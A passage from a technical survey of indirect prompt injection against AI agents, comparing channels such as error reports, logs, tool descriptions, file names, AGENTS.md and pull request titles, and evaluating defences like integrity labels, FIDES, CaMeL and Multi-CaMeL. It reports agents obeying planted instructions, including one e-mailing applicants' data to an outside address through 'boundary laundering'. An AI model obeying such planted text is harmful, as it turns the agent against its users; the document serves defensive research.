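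These exceptions keep pages working, but an attacker can use them. The extension would delete Saxton's comment and white text. It would leave his switched-off block and alt text unless their wording matched a known attack. It might also leave the one-pixel element, because websites use a similar technique for screen-reader text. Han's encryption advice, which a detector missed in tool descriptions, would probably pass this filter too.

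Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing the tree with the screenshot and flagging anything that appears only in the tree. Legitimate alt text would always be flagged too, since browsers don't normally display it, so the check would need another way to tell descriptions from instructions.

Stripping also doesn't stop attacks in visible text. Intelligibberish's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked in the Wild* (2026) reports that attackers in Unit 42's data used plain, visible text 37.8% of the time. This is much higher than the visible share in Khodayari and colleagues' study, perhaps because Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring rather than a general crawl.

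Saxton uses a different control, which treats hidden and visible text alike. Once an agent has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or executing anything for the rest of the run. He tests this rule by replaying tool calls after any change to the settings. The rule suits an agent that only answers questions. An agent that has to read a page and then fill in its form couldn't work under it, so the developer would have to check each action, as Anthropic's classifier does.

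## Which channels developers, models and filters treat as trusted

Blocking an agent's actions works no matter which field carried the planted text. If the agent has to keep its tools, safety depends on how the developer inserted the field, how the model reads it and whether a filter catches the attack. The table compares the channels on these points. Most entries in the third column are inferences from how products handled the text, because few developers write down their assumptions.

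| Channel | Who can write to it | What the developer assumed | Does the user see it first? | Did a filter inspect it? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry error reports | Anyone who copies a site's public key | Forged reports are rare and only a nuisance | Only on the dashboard | None reported; Sentry later blocked one string | Vendor's test on more than 100 agents |
| Cloud logs | Anyone who can send a request that fails | Logs describe the system's own behaviour | Only by opening the entry | Yes, and commercial guardrails missed nearly everything | Controlled tests, and a flaw that Google fixed |
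| Tool errors | The tool's operator, or a service it calls | Errors help the agent recover | Depends on the client | Not tested | Mixed experiments; VATS failed on two finished agents |
| File names | Anyone who can add a file, including a library's author | The user has vouched for the folder | Only by reading the file list | None reported | Demonstrated in two products, without success rates |
| AGENTS.md and similar files | Contributors, libraries, websites that start a download | The project's owner wrote the file | Only by opening it | Monitoring stopped an action, not the text | Live attempts and vendor tests |
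| Issue and pull request titles | Anyone with a GitHub account | A title only describes the work | Often after the agent has read it | Anthropic's action strips hidden text but keeps visible text | Several demonstrations, and probably the Cline release |
| Commit messages and author names | Whoever makes the commit | They show who changed what | Partly | None reported | No public hijack; one forged name misled a reviewer |
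| Tool descriptions and server instructions | The server's operator | They explain how to use the tools | Seldom in full | Yes, but detectors missed attacks or flagged harmless text | Controlled tests on several models |
| Alt text and hidden page text | The page's owner, sometimes its visitors | The model reads roughly what the user sees | Usually not | In some products | Controlled tests and a web crawl, with no confirmed losses |

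Developers cannot count on users to read text from any of these channels before the agent acts on it. The filter column mostly shows where tests are missing. Researchers have published detection results for logs, tool descriptions and web pages, but apparently not for file names or tool errors.

### How each kind of trust fails

Developers show which fields they trust by where they put them in the model's input. Cline's workflow pasted issue titles into the same message as the maintainers' instructions, and Codex gives the folder name the user role. An attacker who controls such a field doesn't have to make the text look authoritative, because the harness already gives it authority. In Han's experiment, planted server instructions worked every time if the client passed them to the model, and never otherwise.

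DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, has a less obvious version of the problem. A tool's result can add extra messages to the conversation, and the code gives them the same type as user messages. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a normal way to combine components. Whoever controls a tool's results may therefore be able to add text outside the tool result itself.

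Models can follow planted text even when the harness has marked it correctly, as Claude did with RyotaK's issue description. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that wording can outweigh the role marker. Position may matter too, since a tool description comes before the user's task in the model's input, but experiments so far haven't separated the effects of position and wording.

A filter may not receive the text, as when Amazon's Bedrock guardrail isn't given tool results, or it may misread the format. Log formatting apparently kept some guardrails from detecting attacks, while the instructions in ordinary tool descriptions caused false alarms.

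A fix for one of these failures can leave the others in place. For example, moving a pull request title into a file corrects only the developer's mistake. A filter trained on web pages won't help with a status message it has never been shown.

### OpenAI's rules beside what agents did

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which gives tool results no authority, advises developers to put outside text in a dedicated block if one is available, and otherwise in a format such as JSON. It warns that unmarked text can be extremely hard for a model to distinguish from the developer's instructions. The GitHub workflows that pasted in titles went against this advice, although most of them ran other companies' models.

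The no-authority rule has an exception for delegated authority, which coding agents need. If a user asks for a new feature, OpenAI expects the model to follow the project's AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user.

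An agent that followed these rules should have stopped at the forged Sentry report, because running an unfamiliar package with the developer's full rights is not low risk, even if the advice looks sensible. But the rules depend on the model recognising the risk, and the attacker had disguised the package as a diagnostic tool.

OpenAI also tells the model to consider where a file is. It says an AGENTS.md file checked into the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a miscellaneous text file in a downloads folder. Forever Security's attack used an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder that was also the agent's current directory. The words "checked into" suggest a file committed to the project, which would exclude the planted one, but the model would have to check the file's history to see whether it was committed.

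It is even less clear how much authority tool descriptions have. According to the same document, a system or developer message lists the available tools with their documentation. Both roles outrank the user, so a poisoned description could carry more authority than the user's request. But a model could instead treat a description in JSON as quoted text, which has no authority.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. In the revised version, manipulation by third parties is now one of three main sources of risk, separate from harmful instructions from users or developers. The rule about controlling side effects moved from the highest level to one that users can override.

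The revision also adds a section on using context, including memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. The rule is useful because it applies whether the new account number came from an e-mail, an invoice or hidden text. OpenAI still says that its production models do not fully reflect the document.

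Anthropic's equivalent, the Claude Constitution, puts more emphasis on character and virtue than on rules of action, according to Mowshowitz. In the cases above, Claude's behaviour didn't match the role the harness gave the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the attacker's CLAUDE.md, which the workflow had loaded as its main instructions. In RyotaK's attack, Claude obeyed an issue description that arrived as a tool result. The models may have differed, but the crudeness of the CLAUDE.md attack probably explains more of the difference.

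### DeepSeek Harness on 16 channels

Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, compared far more channels than most studies. In August 2026 they tested DeepSeek Harness with the model deepseek-v4-flash. They ran the real harness but supplied their own tools. Six tools returned planted material, and eight recorded actions, such as sending an e-mail or transferring money, without carrying them out.

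The researchers tested 16 channels in two modes. In text mode, the model received a written approximation of an item such as a spreadsheet or calendar entry. In file mode, the researchers built the item in its proper format and extracted the text that a model would see. They combined each channel and mode with 35 attacker goals, which gave 1,120 base cases. They ran every case with a plainly worded instruction and with 12 altered versions of it, for 14,560 runs.

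The attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs when scored by fixed rules, such as whether the agent called the expected tool with the attacker's details, and in 5.3% when scored by a language model that read the whole record. Under the fixed rules, the agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of runs. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but achieved no part of the attacker's goal.

These averages combine 32 goals that required the agent to take an action with three that only required it to put a certain string in its answer. The language-model judge found success in 2.5% of runs with the first kind and 35.7% with the second, so more than half of the successes came from the three string goals.

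The table gives the rates of full success by the fixed rules. Each figure covers 455 runs.

| Channel | Text mode | File mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Translations | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Documents | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Web pages | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Calendar events | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Structured data | 4.0% | 4.2% |
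| Transaction records | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Code comments | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| E-mail headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Markdown | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Configuration files | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Log files | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Chat messages | 9.5% | 1.3% |

Hidden Unicode characters, which software processes but doesn't display, never succeeded as an attack in text mode, but they succeeded in 116 of 455 runs in file mode, where the researchers built real files. A developer who tested only in text mode would have concluded that this channel was safe. Ying and colleagues explain that replacing a file with plain text can remove the processing that determines whether the payload reaches the model.

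That one channel also accounts for file mode's higher average, 6.2% against 5.1%. Without it, the averages are about 4.9% for files and 5.4% for text. Attacks in chat messages worked much better as text, so a simplified test can overstate a danger as well as miss one. The language-model judge scored the two modes almost equally, at 5.4% and 5.2%, which suggests that some of the file-mode successes matched the rules without fully achieving the attacker's goal.

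The 16 channels include some that developers easily overlook, such as PDF metadata and e-mail headers, but not tool errors, file names, pull request titles, commit metadata, tool descriptions or alt text. Ying and colleagues recommend version checks and limited privileges for tool descriptions because skills did so badly, but they didn't test those descriptions.

### What "trusted" and "hidden" mean

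"Trusted" and "hidden" can mean different things in different products. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by classifying the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it. Its scheme, published in November, has nine dimensions with two categories each. It includes a dimension only if the difference between the two categories changes what a defence has to observe, where it has to act or what it has to assume.

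| Dimension | One category | The other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source label | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Fragmentation | One payload | Several payloads that work together |
| Visibility | Visible | Hidden |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation |
| Conditionality | No condition | Takes effect only under a stated condition |
| Agent state | No lasting change | Changes memory, skills or settings |
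| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only their details or the answer |
| Original task | Disrupts it | Leaves it intact |

In this scheme, the system's policy determines which sources are trusted. The label doesn't indicate whether the text is safe. In the paper's example, an outsider and a colleague e-mail an agent the same malicious instruction, and the company's system labels the outsider's e-mail untrusted and the colleague's trusted. A client that trusts everything from an installed server would label the forged Sentry report trusted, but a client that kept track of public input would not.

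Saving text to memory can also change its trust label. If an agent saves a rule planted in an untrusted document, the rule may return in a later session as trusted guidance. Deleting the document then doesn't remove the rule.

Whether text is hidden depends on how the page is viewed. An HTML comment doesn't appear on the displayed page, but any person or detector reading the page's code can find it. Chang and colleagues include assistive technology in their definition, so alt text could be hidden from a sighted user but available to someone using a screen reader.

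An attack can be hidden from human readers and also arrive through a source the model trusts. In one of the six documented attacks that Chang and colleagues classify, Johann Rehberger put invisible instructions into a legitimate skill from OpenAI's collection. Claude treated the installed skill as trusted, and a person reading the file normally would not have seen the added text. A developer who checked only the skill's origin or only its visible text would have missed the attack.

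The nine dimensions don't record which field carried the instruction. An attack in a file name and one in an error message could get identical labels, so the scheme can't show that nobody has tested error messages. Developers can still use it to describe both cases more precisely than with "trusted" or "hidden" alone.

### What a good benchmark score leaves untested

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, has four settings: office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Chang and colleagues counted 949 combinations of user task and attacker's goal in these settings, which mainly concern everyday content such as messages, bills and bookings rather than error messages or tool descriptions. InjecAgent, from 2024, also tests injection in agents that use tools, but Chang and colleagues didn't classify it.

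IPIArena, a newer benchmark, comes from the public competition Dziemian and colleagues ran. Its 41 scenarios cover tool use, coding and computer use, and its attacks use overlooked places such as code comments and configuration files. But neither AgentDojo nor IPIArena specifies whether the system trusts the source of the planted text, so a low attack success rate on either can't show how an agent would treat the same words in a channel its developer trusts.

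A large benchmark isn't necessarily varied. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 unique attacks, but all of them target an e-mail assistant in four scenarios. Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks for every possible pairing of categories from different dimensions, and 19 of the 144 pairs appeared in none of them. Most of the missing pairs involved rarer properties, such as an attack being hidden, conditional or split into several parts.

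To show what such gaps can conceal, they then had another model rewrite the attacks in 40 AgentDojo office cases where GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every attack. The new attacks were related to the user's task, depended on a condition and changed only details or answers. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6-Luna rose from 0% to 17.5% (7 of the 40 cases).

| Defence | Attack success on new cases | User's task completed |
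| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected instructions | 7.5% | 90% |

Another defence, MELON, let through 20% of attacks. That is one more case than with no defence, a difference that means little in a sample of 40. CaMeL had a low attack rate, but the agent using it completed only about a quarter of its users' tasks.

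OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Near-perfect scores on those tests no longer help a developer choose between models. They are also weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in pull request titles or tool errors if the tests never put attacks there.

### Does the channel matter?

One could argue that comparing channels is of little use. If a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, it should fail in much the same way wherever the text comes from, and developers would do better to train the model and restrict its tools than to catalogue every field.

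Han's encryption advice worked as well in a document as in a tool description. Chang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-Luna's failure rate without moving the planted text to a different kind of source. In the DeepSeek Harness tests, changing the wording made about as much difference as most changes of channel. In text mode, telling the model to ignore its context worked 0.2% of the time, while pretending that the task was already complete worked 16.6%.

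A channel's average can be a poor guide to its risk in a particular setting. Log files were among the safest channels in DeepSeek Harness, at 2.4%, yet GPT-4o ran the exact planted command in more than half of the LogJack trials. The models and harnesses differed, as did the situation, since LogJack's agents were looking for problems to fix.

But the channel does seem to have some effect on the model. Ying and colleagues used the same goals and 13 wordings in every channel, and attacks placed in skills succeeded about three times as often as those in the average channel. A skill exists to tell the agent how to work, so the model has more reason to follow it. The user's request presumably varied with the channel too, so this is strong evidence about skills as agents use them but weaker evidence about the effect of the label alone.

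The argument is much less convincing as advice to people who run agents. Even if a model were equally likely to obey an issue title and a tool description, far more people can write the title. The channel also determines whether a filter receives the text and whether a person could notice it. Developers can change those things without waiting for a model that never confuses data with instructions.

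## What a complete account of an agent's inputs would contain

Developers have to know that an agent reads a field before they can control who writes to it or have a filter inspect it. They usually can't learn this from documentation, because what the agent reads depends on the harness, the connected tools and the task. They have to capture what the model receives and trace each piece back to the people who could have written it.

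### Listing the fields

The capture should contain the exact request the harness sends to the model at each step of several ordinary tasks. At least one task should include a failed tool call, since some text appears only when something goes wrong. If another company hosts the model, its server may add text that the developer can't capture.

The developer then splits the captured text into fields. Any piece that a different person could have written counts separately, so an error message that quotes a customer's postcode contains two fields. Each field needs five entries:

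- its possible writers, including people the developer never had in mind
- its parser, the program that turned the original into text for the model
- its place in the prompt, such as the user's message or a tool result
- who else sees it, and so might notice a planted instruction
- the actions it could influence

Suppose a shopping site has an agent that investigates faults. The agent can read the code, the logs and an error tracker, comment on pull requests, and deploy a new version of the site. The table gives the first four entries for ten of the fields the agent reads.

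| Field | Possible writers | Parser | Place in the prompt | Who else sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | The developer | None | User message | The developer |
| AGENTS.md | Maintainers, contributors, libraries that write files during a build | Harness copies the whole file | Instructions near the start | Reviewers, if someone commits it |
| Error tracker's tool description | The error tracker's company | Tool list in JSON | Tool definitions | Hardly anyone |
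| Note from an earlier session | Unknown | A model summarised the session | Instructions near the start | Anyone who opens the memory file |
| Pull request title | Anyone with a GitHub account | Prompt template | User message | Everyone on GitHub |
| Branch name | The contributor | Git command | Tool result | Everyone on GitHub |
| File names | Contributors and libraries' authors | Directory listing | Tool result | Anyone who lists the folder |
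| Log message | Programmers, and visitors whose input it quotes | Log search tool | Tool result | Whoever opens that entry |
| Error report title | Anyone who copies the site's public key | Conversion to Markdown | Tool result | Users of the dashboard |
| Deployment error | The hosting company and services it relies on | None, copied word for word | Tool result | Usually nobody |

The fifth entry is almost the same for every row because text normally stays in the context, so each field can influence every later action, including a deployment. The entries differ only if the harness keeps some text away from the model that chooses the actions.

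Many companies already keep a bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. For an AI system, it might also include models and datasets. It would show that this agent uses the error tracker's server, but not that strangers can write the titles of the reports. Every part of Sentry's service was genuine in Tenet's attack, so nobody would have found a problem by checking even a perfect list of components.

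Ying and colleagues come closer to a complete account. They advise users of DeepSeek Harness to keep each tool result labeled with its source, level of trust and format. These labels roughly cover who wrote the text and what parses it, but not who else sees it or where it ends up in the prompt.

### Testing the list with markers

To check the list, the developer can put a different meaningless code word in each field, run an ordinary task and search the captured requests for all ten. Pasquini and colleagues' shield for logs finds the fields that strangers can write to in much the same way. The code words don't have to persuade the model, because the test measures only what reaches it. The code words should go into real files and requests, since the DeepSeek Harness tests showed that pasted text can give a different result.

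Suppose nine of the ten code words reach the agent, and the tenth is missing because it was in a file name and the directory listing stopped after 200 names. File names could still carry an attack, because an attacker could pick one that comes earlier in the alphabet. A model can also drop a code word when it summarises the surrounding text, but a planted instruction might survive in different words.

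The captured requests also contain three fields that nobody had listed: the latest commit message, its author's name, and a notice that a software library printed during the tests. The agent therefore received 12 fields, and the developer knows who wrote eight of them, or 67%. The other four are the note from the earlier session, whose source nobody can identify, and the three unlisted fields. Tracing the commit message and author name to the contributor raises the share to 10 of 12, or 83%.

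A high share shows that the developer has done the tracing, but the agent may still be unsafe, because a field that anyone on the internet can write to counts as known. The share also leaves out any field that appears only in a rare failure until a test causes that failure. The result goes out of date, so Ying and colleagues advise repeating tests after any change to the prompts, tools, skills, parsers, model or permissions.

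### The integrity-label rule

A harness can use the list of writers to decide which actions to allow. It gives each field an integrity label, which records how much the field's writers are trusted. An action gets the lowest label among the fields that could have influenced it and runs only if that label meets the action's requirement.

Suppose the shopping company uses three levels: 2 for its own developers, 1 for companies whose tools it has chosen, and 0 for everyone else. Posting a comment requires level 0, deploying the site requires level 1, and changing access permissions requires level 2.

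A developer asks the agent to deploy the latest approved version once an outage has ended. With memory switched off, the context starts with the request (label 2), the maintainers' approved copy of AGENTS.md (2) and the error tracker's tool description (1). The lowest label is 1, so the agent could deploy the site but not change permissions.

The agent then checks the logs to see whether the outage is over. One line contains a visitor's search, so that line is labeled 0. The calculation is now min(2, 2, 1, 0) = 0, below the requirement for a deployment. The harness blocks the deployment and requests the developer's approval.

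The rule applies regardless of what the text says, so an attacker can't get past it with better wording. This also means it can't exempt harmless text, such as a visitor's search for shoes.

DeepSeek Harness already has a suitable place to enforce such a rule. According to Ying and colleagues, it can run a check before each tool call, and no later component can reverse a refusal.

The rule's main drawback is that contexts soon become wholly untrusted. The log line blocks every later deployment in that session too. A summary of the log would have the same label. Starting a new session restores the agent's permissions, but the agent loses what it learned from the log.

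Costa, Köpf and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure this effect in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They gave an ordinary GPT-4o agent a similar rule with two levels, trusted and untrusted, and a separate rule about confidential data. The share of Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, with no attacker involved.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to avoid most of this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It stores any field less trusted than the context in memory and shows the planner a placeholder instead. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading what it stands for.

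For example, a user might ask for three e-mails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The planner fetches the e-mails and receives placeholders. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the e-mails, and receives another placeholder for the summary. It then sends the summary. A planted instruction might spoil the summary, but it can't make the planner send a different e-mail.

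If the planner needs information from the text, it can open the placeholder, which lowers the context's label. It can also have the second model return yes or no to a narrow question. A policy may accept that answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into it.

Labels in this framework can also be sets of possible writers. If Alice or Bob could have written one document, and Bob or Carol another, text that combines the two gets the label {Alice, Bob, Carol}. These sets are the first column of the inventory, which the software updates as the agent works.

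The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each setup completed without attacks. OpenAI has since superseded both models.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent with the rules, GPT-4o | FIDES with the rules, GPT-4o | FIDES with the rules, o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
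| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The policies did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance on travel tasks because they allowed many travel actions in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. FIDES did worse on these tasks with GPT-4o, which often mishandled the placeholders.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with the rules switched off, and none with them on. Three attacks still succeeded under AgentDojo's own scoring with the rules on, but the researchers excluded them because the policy had blocked the action, allowed it as harmless, or did not cover it.

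The labels in this test were unusually accurate because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The result shows that the rules work when the inventory is complete, but the test included no attacks through a field that somebody forgot to label.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that one model turns the user's request into a Python program, which determines every tool call the agent could make. A second model, which has no tools, handles outside text. Its answers become values in the program, but the first model doesn't see them. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks these records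 before each tool call and allows or denies the call.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. A later test suggests that this rate depends heavily on whether CaMeL's policies are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. With the policies off, it completed 66.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With them on, it completed 37.5% with each model.

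Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 scored runs without policies and in none of the 588 with them, so most of the protection in this test came from the fixed plan. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the user's task would never include. For example, an agent summarising recent payments has no step in its plan for sending money.

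Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, in a programming language that tracks labels through every operation, and proved mathematically that the tracking is sound. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs.

Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Randori can pay a bill from a file only if it "endorses" the untrusted data, which means explicitly accepting it for a sensitive action. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but its completion rate with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75.0% to 62.5%.

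### Errors, tool descriptions and file names in these systems

All of these systems track the data tools return, but they differ in how they handle the fields developers tend to overlook. Multi-CaMeL in the table is Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension of CaMeL to groups of agents.

| System | Tool descriptions | Error messages | File names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDES | Trusted by assumption | Ordinary tool results, with whatever label the developer gives them | Ordinary tool results |
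| CaMeL | Trusted by assumption | Tracked, until an error makes the planner start again | Tracked, but a program could lose the label |
| Multi-CaMeL | Trusted by assumption | Tracked, with no retries | Tracked |
| Randori | Part of a tool library that the developer must secure | Tracked, including through retries | Trusted unless the developer labels their source |

Tool descriptions are the clearest gap, because the planner reads them before it makes its plan. CaMeL relies on them even more than an ordinary agent does, because its planner has to write code for handling a tool's results before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add the format of the results to every description. A poisoned description like those in *Log-To-Leak* could put the attacker's step into the plan, which the system would then trust.

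When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner try again, but the code that manages these retries sits outside the part that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues point out that each new attempt therefore starts as trusted, even though it depends on error messages from the last one. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

Multi-CaMeL avoids the problem by not restarting failed programs. In one published example, the planner, Claude Fable 5, decided in advance that if another agent returned an error, the program would ask it a simpler question. The program only checked whether the reply began with an error marker, so the planner never read the message. Patel and Pai's planted step "before retrying" would not have affected such a plan.

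FIDES has no separate rule for file names, but in the Slack tests it treated channel names as untrusted and hid them, and a developer could do the same for file names. CaMeL tracks file names as it does other results. However, Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the combined text counted as trusted. Programs often do this with file names, for example to build a path or a message.

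Field names need labels too. FIDES builds placeholders partly from the field names in a result, so in one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the planner requests a hotel's reviews and receives a placeholder that contains the hotel's name. This was harmless because the user had supplied the name. But in the forged Sentry report, the attacker chose some of the field names, and a system that copied FIDES's placeholder design could show those names to the planner.

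### Why the list stays incomplete

Even a careful inventory describes the agent only as it was during the test, and an MCP server can add a tool or rewrite a description the next day. Unlisted fields are especially risky in Randori, because its underlying language treats any value without a label as trusted and public. If the language treated unlabelled values as untrusted, a gap in the inventory would lead to a blocked action instead of a successful attack. This would be safer, but it would interrupt users more often.

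One format can also contain another, as when an e-mail carries a spreadsheet whose cells contain comments by several people. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled only one level down, so everything inside a nested record got the same label. A developer who labelled the whole e-mail by its sender would give a stranger's comment the sender's level of trust.

Text can lose its source label when an agent saves it to memory, so Chang and colleagues recommend controls on what an agent writes to memory and how it reuses those notes, in addition to tracking sources within a session. At a minimum, the harness should store the label with each note. It would have to treat notes saved before it began doing so as untrusted.

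Messages between agents can have the same effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies. A user asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction. The main agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

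Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the planted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Multi-CaMeL prevents it by sending instructions and data separately. The main agent's instruction can't contain anything derived from a tool result, and the receiving agent's planner never receives the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. These are the attack success rates:

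| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on individual agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 had a 0% attack success rate without any protection, but the researchers warn against reading this as general resistance.

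On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points (13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5). Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Many tasks failed because they turned out, halfway through, to need a step that wasn't in the agent's plan.

Some signals have no text to label. A program may deploy the site if a status check succeeds and restore the old version if it fails, so whoever controls the check chooses which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it with fake buttons on a screen. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can push the agent towards a dangerous step that is already there. A missing search result or a slow reply could steer the agent in the same way.

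A developer can list these signals as fields, but only after noticing that the program depends on them. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can also miss this kind of dependence. If an untrusted condition makes the program skip a step, the value the step would have changed keeps its old label.

### Limiting actions instead

No inventory will ever be complete, so a developer might prefer to put the effort into limiting what the agent can do, which also works against attacks through unlisted fields. CaMeL's fixed plan has much the same advantage, because it keeps all tool results from the planner, whatever fields they contain.

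This is a good reason to limit actions first, but limiting them still leaves several kinds of harm possible. An attacker can change the details of an action that the agent is allowed to take, as in the bill payment that fooled Randori. The payment policy that Costa and colleagues tested checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but not whether the recipient's account number was. A stricter policy could check both. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a call. But the harness must then be able to trace where the account number came from, which again requires the inventory.

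Some tasks also require the agent to take instructions from a file. When the user told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the planner wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the action. Coding agents receive a similar request whenever a project contains an AGENTS.md, so the developer needs to know who can write to that file.

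Limits on tools also don't protect the agent's answer, as Pandey and Bhujang showed with misleading log summaries. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent recommend a particular destination to the user. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, because the agent takes no forbidden action and reveals nothing private. FIDES can still mark the recommendation as untrusted when showing it to the user.
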